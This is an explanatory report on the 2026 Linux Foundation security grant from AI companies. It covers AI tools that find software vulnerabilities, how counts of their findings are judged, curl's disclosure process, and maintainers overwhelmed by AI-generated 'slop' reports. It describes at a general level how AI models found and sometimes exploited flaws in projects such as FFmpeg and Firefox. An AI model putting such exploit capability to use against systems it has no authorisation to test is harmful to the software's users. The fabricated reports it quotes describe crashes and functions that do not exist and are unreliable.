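# The Linux Foundation's $12.5 million open source security grant from AI and cloud firms (March 2026)

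## The March 2026 announcement and the terms needed to follow it

On March 17, 2026, the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit organisation that hosts open source software projects, announced $12.5 million in grants for open source security. The money came from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS), GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Two of the foundation's programmes, Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), manage it. The grants are meant to help the people who maintain open source code cope with a surge of security reports, many of them from AI tools, and use AI themselves to fix flaws before attackers find them.

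Open source software is software whose source code anyone may read, use, change and share. Companies build it into their own products, so a small component can end up in banks and phones whose owners have never heard of it. Each project has one or more maintainers, who review proposed changes and publish releases. Some are paid, but many are volunteers. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, hosts much of this code. Its *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together* describes one-person projects that become critical infrastructure before their owners notice.

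A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use to do harm. According to the Linux Foundation, AI has sharply raised the speed and scale at which people find vulnerabilities, and maintainers lack the resources and tools to keep up. Someone has to triage each report by deciding whether it is real, new, in scope and serious. AWS distinguished two sources of this load: "AI slop", which is reports that look plausible but describe no real vulnerability, and accurate reports, which also need a quick response. The distinction matters for how the money is spent, because a better filter against slop would not help a maintainer who has many real flaws to fix.

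The Linux Foundation hosts projects such as Linux, Kubernetes, Node.js and PyTorch. It already worked with companies including Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Alpha-Omega, which began in 2022, gives open source projects and the foundations that support them grants for security work. It reports an annual budget of over $7 million, so the $12.5 million announced in March is large by its standards. In *Scaling Open Source Security with AI*, it set a goal of reaching at least 10,000 critical projects.

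The OpenSSF is an industry body, with 117 member organisations in 2025, that works on security standards, tools and free training. In its post on the grant, OpenSSF (2026) described its part as support for overworked maintainers who must triage and process AI-generated reports. The announcement does not specify how the money is divided between the two programmes or how long they have to spend it.

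### Seven names, five donors

The seven names belong to five corporate groups, since GitHub is part of Microsoft and Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory. The donors also count themselves this way. AWS listed AWS, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Google's *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with "Microsoft/GitHub" as a single entry. GitHub listed itself but not Microsoft.

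Only AWS has published a figure that it ties to the March grant: $2.5 million. Each group may have paid the same amount, since five shares of that size make exactly $12.5 million. The foundation's *OpenSSF welcomes new members veteran cybersecurity expert as general manager* reports that Microsoft and Google each put $2.5 million into an earlier round of Alpha-Omega funding. On April 7, three weeks after the announcement, Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had donated $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and the OpenSSF through the Linux Foundation.

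It is unclear whether that donation was Anthropic's part of the March grant. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to search for vulnerabilities. Anthropic counted the $2.5 million, along with $1.5 million for the Apache Software Foundation, towards the $4 million in donations it was committing under the programme, which suggests it was new money. But it also wrote of the donation in the past tense, which would fit a gift it had already made in March. Jim Zemlin, the Linux Foundation's chief executive, repeated the figure the same day in *Introducing Project Glasswing* (2026) and also did not connect it to the earlier grant. Google, GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI gave no amounts in their statements. The companies probably contributed equal shares, but this is an inference.

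On the day of the announcement, GitHub also added $5.5 million to its own Secure Open Source Fund, partly in Azure credits, which are prepaid and can be spent only on Microsoft's cloud. GitHub's post lists this sum separately from the $12.5 million, but a reader could easily mistake it for GitHub's contribution to the grant. The fund is a separate, older programme that GitHub launched with $1.25 million for 125 projects and a different set of backers, including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, American Express, Shopify and Stripe. Each project that GitHub accepted for the spring 2026 session received $10,000, cloud credits worth $100,000 and three weeks of security training.

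### Why the donors said they were paying

AWS made the most detailed case. It cited Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's models, had found and validated more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open source projects, and argued that attackers can use powerful models too. AWS also said it had a stake because it builds its cloud services on open source, and that maintainers should not have to make the repairs alone. Stormy Peters, AWS's head of open source strategy, said in the Linux Foundation announcement that the models creating the problem could also solve it, given better tools and cooperation across the industry.

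Google's Kotsovinos and Flynn wanted to move from finding flaws to deploying fixes, and to put advanced tools directly into maintainers' hands. The remaining donors spoke more generally. Mark Russinovich of Microsoft called on the industry to protect shared infrastructure, while GitHub's Kyle Daigle mentioned maintainer burnout. Anthropic's Vitaly Gudanets described the grant as an investment in the foundations that a safe transition to "transformative AI" depends on, and Dane Stuckey of OpenAI stressed the need to listen to maintainers.

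These statements were written for a press release and deserve the weight usually given to one. In their own posts about the grant, three of the donors also promoted AI products or tools: Amazon's security agents, Google's Big Sleep and CodeMender, and GitHub's Copilot. A company that wants maintainers to adopt its tools has a commercial reason to pay for their adoption, though this is compatible with everything its executives said about shared responsibility. Greg Kroah-Hartman of the Linux kernel project was the only person in the announcement to express scepticism, doubting that grants alone would be enough.

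### One vulnerability, from private report to public notice

The maintainers of curl, a program and code library for transferring data over networks, keep unusually full public records, so one of curl's flaws can serve as an example. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, put the number of installations at over twenty billion in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), a post on his blog, daniel.haxx.se.

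Curl's *CVE-2025-9086* (2025) describes a flaw in how curl handled cookies, the small pieces of data that websites use to recognise returning visitors. Once a site marks a cookie as secure, an unencrypted page on the same host must not overwrite it. If curl followed a redirect to such a page, and the page set a cookie of the same name with a bare slash as its path, curl compared the two cookies' paths incorrectly and read memory just past the end of the space it had set aside. Curl could then crash or, depending on what that memory contained, let the insecure page replace the secure cookie.

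Big Sleep, an AI tool from Google DeepMind, found the mistake. Curl received the report on August 11, 2025 through HackerOne, an online service for private vulnerability reports, where only a few trusted members of the project can read them. Smaller projects seldom have even a few people to do this. Ulises Gascon, a security engineer funded by Alpha-Omega to work on Node.js, wrote in Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA* (GitHub Security Advisory) that in most projects on GitHub a private report goes to a single person. The people who then triage the report, write the fix and ship the release are mostly unpaid.

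The next step is triage. Under curl's disclosure policy, someone on the security team first confirms that a human has seen the report. The team then investigates and either accepts the report or explains why it will not. Much of this work is judging scope, so the team can reject a report that describes the code correctly. For example, curl's maintainers do not count a small memory leak as a vulnerability, nor a fault that appears only when another program uses curl in a way its documentation rules out.

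A scan from May 2026 shows how many findings can be rejected at this stage. Alpha-Omega had arranged for someone with access to Anthropic's Mythos model to run it over curl's code, and the resulting report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg and his colleagues spent some hours on them and accepted one, of low severity, according to daniel.haxx.se. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already covers, and the last was an ordinary bug. In what follows, a valid report is one that describes a real vulnerability the project accepts as its own to fix, so one of these five findings qualifies. A duplicate is a report of a flaw that someone else has already reported.

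The cookie flaw passed, and the team rated it low on a four-step scale that runs up to critical. An attacker would have to control the unencrypted site or intercept the traffic, and even then could not choose what lay in the stray memory. Stenberg wrote the fix himself. On GitHub, according to Gascon's guide, a project's automated tests do not run in the temporary private copy where the maintainer prepares the repair. The maintainer has to check by hand for problems those tests would normally catch.

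Alongside the fix, the team drafts a security advisory, a public notice that describes the vulnerability, the affected versions and what users should do. The team also needs a number from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that gives each known vulnerability its own number so that developers and users can be sure they mean the same flaw. Curl has the authority to assign its own CVE numbers, while other projects request theirs from an organisation that has it. Gascon expected about 100,000 new entries in 2026, and the count had reached 88,601 by October 29, more than double the figure for the same date a year earlier.

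On September 5 curl's team alerted a private mailing list for the people who package software for Linux and similar operating systems, so they could prepare their own updates. On September 10, thirty days after the report, it released version 8.16.0 and published the advisory with it. The release, like any other, protects only those who install it. The time from report to release varies, and was forty-one days for curl's *CVE-2026-8926* (2026), which a researcher at the security company Aisle reported on May 14, 2026. That fix came out in a release with patches for 18 vulnerabilities, the most in any single curl update, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*.

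This sequence is called coordinated disclosure. The finder reports a flaw privately, and nobody publishes it until a fix is ready or an agreed time has passed. In open source, publishing the fix also reveals the flaw, because anyone can read the changed lines and work out what was wrong with the old ones. Under curl's policy, the team therefore warns distributors no more than seven days before a release and moves a private fix into the public code no more than 48 hours before it.

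However, secrecy limits who can help fix a flaw. Curl's maintainers now reserve it for flaws of high or critical severity and ask reporters to file less severe ones in the public issue tracker, where anyone can help fix them. Under that rule, the cookie flaw, which was rated low, would have been public before a fix existed.

Curl also paid $505 for the report. This was a bug bounty, a reward that a project or company offers for valid reports. Bounties draw skilled people to code that nobody else pays them to inspect, but they also attract people who are mainly hoping for the money. Senders lose very little if a report is invalid, because the project has to check it. Curl no longer offers bounties.

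## How AI systems find flaws in open source code

Big Sleep, the Google tool that found curl's cookie flaw, is an AI agent. It combines a language model with ordinary programming tools, such as a debugger, so that the model can run a program and use the results to choose what to try next. Anthropic and the security company Palo Alto Networks have built similar systems.

### From a guess to a report

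A large project can have thousands of files, and most of them contain nothing an attacker could use, so an agent needs a way to choose where to look. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup in which Anthropic's model first rates each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain a flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that handles data from the internet or checks users' identities gets a 5. Separate copies of the model then each take a different file, starting with the highest rated, so they are less likely to all find the same flaw.

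The model reads the code and guesses what could go wrong in it. Past fixes are a good source of guesses. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic report that Claude Opus 4.6 found no flaws in Ghostscript, a program that processes PDF files, by fuzzing or by reading the code directly. It then read the project's history and found an earlier security fix. It searched for other places that used the same function and found one that the fix had missed.

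To test a guess, the agent runs the program in an isolated environment with an input meant to trigger the flaw. If nothing happens, it revises the guess or drops it. If the program misbehaves as predicted, the agent writes a report that includes the input and the steps to reproduce the problem. In Anthropic's setup, another copy of the model then reads the report and filters out findings that are real but too minor to matter.

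False findings mostly begin as wrong guesses by the model, which may misread the code or assume that an attacker controls a value that another part of the program has already checked. Testing catches more of these mistakes for some types of flaw than for others. Memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the space set aside for it, are easy to confirm because a standard tool can detect the error as it happens. Logic errors are harder to confirm because the program keeps running normally. If a website shows one customer's files to another, for example, only someone who knows what the site is supposed to do can tell that anything is wrong. Anthropic's researchers concentrated on memory errors partly because they are easier to confirm.

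A reliable crash proves only that there is a bug. The finding still has to pass triage, and four of the five "confirmed" findings in the Mythos report on curl failed.

### What fuzzing and fixed-rule scanners miss

Programmers were automating the search for flaws long before language models. Fuzzing feeds a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and watches for crashes. It produces few false findings because each finding comes with an input that broke the program, but it tests only the code those inputs reach. A fixed-rule scanner searches code without running it, looking for patterns that the scanner's developers have listed as dangerous. This lets it cover all the code quickly, but it also flags a lot of harmless code.

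Opus 4.6 found a memory flaw in OpenSC, a program for reading smart cards. It first searched the code for functions that programmers often misuse, as a scanner would, and then identified a series of calls that could write past the end of the program's allotted memory. According to Carlini and colleagues, existing fuzzers had rarely tested that line because an input had to meet many conditions to reach it.

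For a similar reason, years of fuzzing missed a flaw that Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. When FFmpeg decodes a frame of video, it uses a reserved number to mark the areas that don't yet belong to any "slice" of the frame. An attacker can build a frame with so many slices that one of them gets the reserved number, and the program then writes outside its memory. Real videos use only a handful of slices per frame, and the random changes made in fuzzing are very unlikely to produce the tens of thousands needed. The flaw had been exploitable in principle for 16 years, though Anthropic's researchers doubted that anyone could build a working attack.

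The Chrome security team reported in Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) that fuzzing remains especially good at finding bugs caused by interactions between distant parts of the browser's code.

### The results behind the grant

Google's first large experiment used AI to improve fuzzing. Its OSS-Fuzz service, which tests open source projects continuously, had reported and helped fix over 11,000 vulnerabilities in eight years. A fuzzer needs a small program, called a fuzz target, to pass its inputs to the part of the code under test, and writing fuzz targets by hand is slow. In 2023 Google began using a language model to draft them and fix errors that stopped them from running. It later also used AI to sort through the resulting crashes.

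By November 2024, Google (2024) had used this method to test more than 370,000 additional lines of code across 272 projects. It found 26 new vulnerabilities, all in projects that had already undergone hundreds of thousands of hours of fuzzing. One was in OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the internet depends on, and had probably been there for two decades. Google reported it on September 16, and OpenSSL published a fix on October 16. Google did not say how many of the 26 vulnerabilities maintainers had fixed, but each finding had at least a crash as evidence.

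Big Sleep does more of the reasoning itself. Google Project Zero (2024), the company's team for finding unknown vulnerabilities, tested it on SQLite, a widely used database engine. The researchers gave the agent recent code changes and asked it to look for related flaws that might remain. Running on Gemini 1.5 Pro, it found a function that mishandled a special value of −1 and wrote a database query that crashed the program. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the day they received the report, before the faulty code reached an official release. The researchers then failed to find the same flaw with 150 hours of processor time spent on fuzzing, but thought a fuzzer built specifically for the target would probably do at least as well as Big Sleep.

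In 2025 Big Sleep found another SQLite flaw that attackers were apparently preparing to use, according to The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*. Google's threat analysts had seen signs of the preparation but could not identify the flaw, Techzine reported. That August, Google announced 20 more findings, mostly in open source software such as FFmpeg and the image editor ImageMagick. None had a fix yet. Big Sleep found and reproduced each flaw, and a human expert at Google checked it before the company reported it, according to Ammon News' *Google says its AI-based bug hunter found 20 security vulnerabilities*.

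According to It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"*, FFmpeg's maintainers objected to Google, a very rich company, using AI to find flaws in volunteers' code without supplying fixes. One report concerned a bug in the code for decoding the video format of a 1995 computer game, *Rebel Assault II*. The bug affected the game's first 10 to 20 frames. It was real, so the report was not AI slop in the usual sense, but it mattered to hardly anyone.

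The last and by far the largest result came from Anthropic. In February 2026, Carlini and colleagues announced that Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open source software. AWS later cited this figure to explain its donation. The researchers had given the model the latest versions of the projects and standard programming tools, but no special instructions on how to find flaws. The model critically reviewed the crashes it had found, removed duplicates and ranked the rest. Anthropic's security researchers validated the initial findings and wrote patches by hand, and the company hired outside researchers when the number of findings grew.

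The checking was fairly careful, but people working for the finder did all of it. The announcement also gave no total for fixes. It described three flaws as patched, in Ghostscript, OpenSC and CGIF, a library for GIF images. Two weeks later, in *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure*, Malcolm (2026) told a security mailing list that none of the three seemed to have a CVE number. The Ghostscript and OpenSC fixes were in the projects' public code but not yet in a release, so most users would not have had them.

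Guy Azari, who once did security research for Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks, told The Register that only two or three of the 500 flaws had a fix, according to a summary on Slashdot (2026). He may have been counting only the flaws Anthropic had named, since the company was still reporting the others privately. Either way, when the donors announced the grant in March, there was good evidence that the model could find large numbers of serious flaws but almost no public evidence that large numbers had been fixed.

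Two smaller results from the same months are easier to judge because the people responsible for the code decided which findings counted. In *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, Schneier (2026) noted that an AI system from the security company Aisle had found all twelve vulnerabilities fixed in OpenSSL's release of January 27, 2026. On March 6, in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) described a two-week search of the Firefox browser with Opus 4.6. They scanned nearly 6,000 files and sent 112 reports to Mozilla, which makes Firefox. The reports yielded 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high severity. Firefox 148 fixed most of the issues.

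### How far the models moved after March

Anthropic announced another model, Mythos Preview, in April. It reported that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the model, compared with the 22 that Opus 4.6 had found two versions earlier. The two searches may also have differed in effort, but that alone is unlikely to explain a twelvefold increase.

Anthropic's own tests support this. The company runs its models on about 1,000 projects from OSS-Fuzz and grades the worst crash they cause on a five-level scale, where the fifth level means complete control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6's best result was a single crash at the third level, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth level on ten fully patched targets. Mythos Preview was also much better at turning known flaws into attacks. It produced 181 working attacks in a test on Firefox's JavaScript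 engine, compared with two for Opus 4.6. Anthropic had removed some of the browser's other defences for that test, so these were not complete attacks on the Firefox that people use.

The searches were cheap compared with professional security work. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000. They produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warned against giving that figure much weight, because nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

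There is less public evidence about OpenAI's models. In May, Palo Alto Networks said it had found 75 vulnerabilities in its own products after starting to use Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, more than seven times its usual monthly number. Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* (2026) gives a combined total for the two models, so it does not show how much OpenAI's model contributed. The vulnerabilities were also in the company's own products, which it has paid staff to repair.

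Palo Alto Networks then turned to open source. Its research group, Unit 42, built NOVA, a system that uses models from several developers. *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst* (Zou, 2026) reports that NOVA found 14,090 confirmed vulnerabilities in 3,915 projects in two months. NOVA reads a project's code and history, picks out possible flaws and writes a test for each one. A separate step repeats the test in a clean environment. The system then drafts a patch and a report, and people are involved only in the final review.

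The mix of flaws was very different from what fuzzers find. Memory errors, miscalculations and flaws that exhaust a machine's resources made up only 8% of the findings. The rest were mainly errors of logic and meaning, such as letting users see or change things they should not. If NOVA's testing is sound, this greatly extends what automated tools can do, because these flaws do not cause a crash.

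Different models also found different vulnerabilities. In a comparison across 14 projects, the model that found the most had 235 confirmed vulnerabilities, 185 of which no other model found. A project that fixes everything one model reports should therefore expect more reports when someone runs a different model.

"Confirmed", however, means that Unit 42's own pipeline reproduced the flaw. Zou does not say how many of the 14,090 flaws maintainers had accepted or fixed. The company was also using the research to promote a product that blocks attacks on flaws before a patch exists, and a higher count strengthens the case for buying that product.

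Google's Chrome team, which had the advantage of repairing its own code, fixed 1,072 security bugs in two consecutive versions in mid-2026, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. AI helped find, sort and repair them. The team's agents found one bug that had been in the browser for more than 13 years. Big Sleep and CodeMender, Google's tool for writing fixes, now check changes to Chrome every day, and in May Google stopped over 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users this way.

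The newest models have continued the trend. On October 29, Google said that its Gemini 4 Carbon model scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, a test of security skills, and beat rival models (Kovacs, *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model*, 2026). Only vetted defenders can use it so far. A test score isn't direct evidence about open source projects, but other evidence suggests that AI is already changing what people find there and elsewhere. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports that AI has measurably affected how fast vulnerabilities are found and which types are found. In an article about that study, Kovacs reported that flaws found by AI were more likely to let an attacker run code on someone else's machine.

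### How to read a count of findings

SRLabs, a security research company, responded to Anthropic's count of 500 by saying that "vulnerability counts are not outcomes". It argued that risk in open source falls only after maintainers accept a report, merge a fix and ship it in a release. Anthropic (2026) now publishes a dashboard that tracks findings from Mythos Preview and its other models through most of these stages. The figures for November 2 show how much the total depends on which stage is counted.

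| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 skipped review by an outside firm and went directly to maintainers, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. Many reports are recent, so the number of patches will lag behind. Still, about one report in eight had led to a known patch, and it is accurate to say either that the programme found nearly 38,000 candidate flaws or that it got 629 repaired.

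The outside firms judged 94% of the findings they reviewed to be real, but that rate may not hold for all 37,966 candidates. Anthropic sends the most serious-looking findings for review first, so the sample is not random. The software company Echo made this objection to an earlier version of the figures, in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. "Real" findings can also include ones that would not be valid reports. Under the definitions in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), duplicates count as real, and so do bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, perhaps because they fall outside what the project tries to protect against.

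The 112 reports sent to Mozilla in the Firefox work revealed only 22 vulnerabilities. Carlini and colleagues wrote that all 112 were "true positives", which is correct in the sense that each described a real bug.

Maintainers also tend to rate flaws as less severe than AI models do. Contractors hired by Anthropic agreed exactly with Mythos Preview's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports, but *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found a wide gap between maintainers and Anthropic's models. Among findings rated by both, the models rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. The comparison covers only findings public enough to compare, and Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but Echo found a difference in the same direction in a smaller set.

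Much of the disagreement is about reachability, meaning whether an attacker could get to the flaw in a normal installation. Mythos Preview rated a flaw in Temporal, a program that coordinates long-running tasks, as critical. Temporal's maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential to exploit it. A model given only the source code can easily miss a condition like this. Ratings also depend on the scale used. Unit 42 rated 28.6% of its findings high or critical under version 3.1 of the standard scoring system, and 39.7% under version 4.0.

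Counting each application exposed to the same flaw can also inflate a total. Unit 42 reported 1,280 flaws in packages that other software uses, and 4,141 cases in which an application was exposed to a flaw in one of its packages. It is unclear whether the total of 14,090 includes those 4,141 cases. If it does, there are far fewer separate flaws to repair, because fixing one package can protect every application that updates to the new version.

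Some reports are also duplicates. Anthropic's totals for reported and acknowledged findings fell between October and November, after the company discovered that many of its reports duplicated one another. Garrity found 18 cases in which a project had patched a flaw before Anthropic reported it. According to VulnCheck, Aisle had found one OpenSSL flaw and supplied the fix well before Anthropic's report arrived. Unit 42 checked its findings against public records and found only 85 matches, but that check could not detect flaws that others had reported privately and that were still unfixed.

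CVE numbers exist outside the finder's own records, but they are an imperfect count of real flaws. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, ran an AI tool for ten months that produced tens of thousands of findings and 12 CVEs, according to Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities*. The tool also searched private corporate code, where flaws don't normally receive a public number, so most of the difference may not be due to mistaken findings. Maintainers also sometimes fix flaws without publishing an advisory, which lowers the count, while weak submissions can inflate it. To avoid weak submissions, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, limits its analysis of the 2026 rise in CVEs to 21 well-known sources, including Linux, Mozilla, Apache and OpenSSL.

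## What a false report costs a maintainer

A report that fails triage still takes up time, usually the maintainer's. On the morning of December 28, 2023, curl received a report of a buffer overflow, a type of memory error, in its code for WebSocket, a protocol for two-way connections over the web. The report was neat, written in proper English, and included a proposed fix, and its sender had a decent record on HackerOne. Within nineteen minutes, Stenberg had read the code three times without finding the overflow, so he asked where it was. The replies mostly described things that weren't there, and he closed the report that afternoon, as he recounted in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*. He suspected that a language model had written the replies but couldn't be sure.

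Anyone can produce a report like this by asking a chatbot for a security problem and pasting the answer into a form. In *Open Source Security in spite of AI* (2026), the slides for a talk, Stenberg put the cost at "almost zero". One of his examples was a report of a crash that never happened, blamed on a function that did not exist. It included a debugger session and the contents of the processor's registers.

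The maintainer then has to do the checking that the sender skipped. A real flaw is often quick to confirm because the maintainer can follow the sender's steps and watch the program fail. If the program doesn't fail, the sender may have left out a step or used a different setup, so the maintainer has to read the code before ruling out the flaw.

Curl received many bad reports before language models. They typically came from people who searched the source code for suspicious patterns and hoped for a reward, and Stenberg could discard them quickly. AI slop takes longer to dismiss because it looks like careful work. A maintainer also can't reject a report just because it sounds like AI, since some people with real findings use AI to translate or tidy their English.

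### Two to eight hours

The most quoted estimate is that a report takes two to eight hours to check rigorously. Christopher Robinson, OpenSSF's chief technology officer, said on the OpenSSF podcast *What's in the SOSS?* that developers had given him this range, and he repeated it in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). The estimate is hearsay from practitioners, not a measured study, and Robinson did not say how many developers he had spoken to.

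Stenberg roughly estimates that three or four members of curl's security team each spend 30 minutes to three hours on each report, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), from CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, gives a range of "hours to days" per report. The estimates roughly agree, but all come from people who feel overloaded.

A simple model shows how the hours add up:

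hours = N × t + N × p × (1 − d) × f

Here N is the number of reports, t is the hours of triage each one takes, p is the share of reports that are valid, d is the share of valid reports that are duplicates, and f is the hours needed to fix one flaw. Maintainers triage every report but fix only distinct, real flaws.

Suppose a project receives 100 reports and spends four hours on each. Five are valid, none of them duplicates, and each fix takes eight hours. The project spends 400 hours on triage and 40 on repairs. The triage time per real flaw, t / p, is 4 / 0.05, or 80 hours. That is two weeks of full-time work to find one flaw that takes a day to fix. If some of the valid reports were duplicates, the triage time per distinct flaw would be higher.

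The table gives t / p, in hours, for Robinson's range and a few valid shares.

| Valid share (p) | t = 2 hours | t = 4 hours | t = 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 80 | 160 |
| 15% | 13 | 27 | 53 |
| 50% | 4 | 8 | 16 |

The model is crude because it assigns every report the same triage time, although a maintainer can dismiss an obvious fake in minutes. It also omits the value that reports of ordinary bugs often have, and does not account for how much time each maintainer has. Stenberg works on curl full time and can absorb the loss of three hours to a bad report, but some of his colleagues may have only three hours a week for the project.

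### The end of curl's bounty

Curl began paying for reports through HackerOne in April 2019, and for years this worked well. By the start of 2024 it had received 415 reports, of which 64 described real vulnerabilities and 77 described ordinary bugs. In spring 2025, Stenberg's *Updated bug bounty stats, six years in* listed 520 reports and 78 vulnerabilities. Vulnerabilities made up 15% of reports both times, and curl had marked only 11 of the 520 reports as AI slop.

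The share of valid reports then fell sharply. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (July 2025) put it at about 5% for the year so far and classed about 20% of reports as AI slop. Even a perfect slop filter would therefore have raised the valid share only to a little over 6%. The remaining reports included a growing amount of what he called "human slop", though he suspected that AI had written some of that too. By February 2026 he put slop at 30 to 70% of submissions and said the exact rate was hard to assess, so curl evidently could not always tell which reports were slop.

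Stenberg had already tried to deter careless senders. In a May 2025 statement reproduced by Willison (2025), he announced that everyone reporting a flaw would have to say whether they had used AI. Those who had could expect follow-up questions to prove that a thinking person was involved, and curl would instantly ban anyone who sent slop. Two months later he described bans as a rather toothless threat, because there were always more senders. HackerOne also lowers a user's reputation when a project rejects a report, but a new user has little reputation to lose and can open another account.

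Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, considered charging people a fee to submit a report, which curl would refund if the report was a proper one. The fee would probably have slowed people down, but he thought it was hostile for a project that wants to be open to everyone, and neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to collect the money.

Public ridicule was another deterrent. Stenberg published slop reports and mocked the worst, and in January 2026 one sender told him that this had ruined their professional life. In his *Daniel's week* email of January 16, Stenberg called that an exaggeration and defended the practice, but conceded that these senders are often ordinary people who have been misled and might learn from the experience.

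Reports to curl still rose, from 86 in 2024 to 181 in 2025, according to the *Daniel's week* email of January 2, 2026. At four hours each, that is 724 hours of triage, up from 344. In one week in December, curl received twelve reports through HackerOne, none of them a confirmed vulnerability, and Stenberg wrote on December 20 that he felt he had done nothing but handle reports all week. In January, seven arrived within sixteen hours. Some described real bugs, which took a good while to deal with, but none was a vulnerability.

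Curl stopped paying for reports at the end of that month. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that the programme had by then paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and that he was still proud of it. Curl's own notice was harsher and blamed bounties for giving people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith", as quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* (2026). Joshua Rogers, a bug hunter known for using AI, thought ending the payments was a great idea, according to etn.se's *cURL removes bug bounties*.

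The decision's effect is unclear. Reports fell in February, but curl had moved from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time, so some senders may not have found the new address. Stenberg's email of February 12 already mentions slop in the new inbox. GitHub also lacked features curl wanted, such as a way to publish rejected reports or label them as slop. On March 1 curl went back to HackerOne, still without rewards (Stenberg, 2026, *curl security moves again*).

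The number of reports then climbed to about double the 2025 rate, but the slop had almost stopped and the valid share was back at 15 to 16%, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026). If money had been the main attraction, the number should have stayed down after curl ended its bounty. Stenberg also asked on Mastodon, a social network, whether other projects had seen the same change. People from more than two dozen said they had, including Python, Django and the Linux kernel. The poll was informal, but it suggests that better AI tools improved the reports more than the end of curl's bounty did.

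The payments may still have attracted some of the worst senders, and curl seems to have lost little by stopping them. In 2025, Stenberg had worried that skilled researchers would leave if the payments ended, but valid reports kept coming. Since 15% of reports were valid, each real flaw took about a third as much triage as in mid-2025, but there were twice as many reports, so the total work increased.

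### Stenberg's view of AI tools

In the May 2025 statement, Stenberg wrote that the curl project had not received a single valid security report made with AI help. In an email of December 13, 2025, he wrote that AI tools had found all three of the curl vulnerabilities then waiting for publication. That same week, he classed two of curl's six new HackerOne reports as clear slop.

By May 2026, tools from Aisle, ZeroPath and OpenAI had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months, and probably a dozen or more CVEs. Stenberg wrote in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that AI analysers are "significantly better" at finding security flaws than any traditional code analyser. He warned that projects that don't use them give attackers time to find the flaws first. He was less impressed by the Mythos model and attributed the excitement about it mainly to marketing.

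This change was somewhat smaller than the turn of "180 degrees" that Robinson described in Poireault (2026), *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. In the post about the WebSocket report, Stenberg had already written that he expected AI security tools to work eventually, and that even a small human check would greatly improve their results. He objected to people passing on a model's output without understanding it. Over the next two years, the tools improved and he saw them find real flaws in his own code.

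### Python, Node.js and Go

Seth Larson, who triages security reports for Python projects, noticed the problem in late 2024. He said in ITPro's *AI 'slop security reports' are driving open source maintainers mad* that reports written by language models took time to refute because they looked legitimate at first glance. He recommended treating such low-quality reports as if they were malicious.

Larson later wrote in *Respecting maintainer time should be in security policies* that reports now often run to the length of a blog post, and that the length alone slows triage. This complaint applies to valid reports too. Curl has the same problem, and Stenberg's email of December 27, 2025 mentions a 736-line report. In the model, long reports raise t whatever the valid share is, so better findings alone will not solve this.

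The OpenJS Foundation's *AI is stress testing open source* describes similar strain at Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser. Volunteers must assess each report themselves, which takes time away from releases, testing and infrastructure. Node.js has since tightened its rules for reporting through HackerOne.

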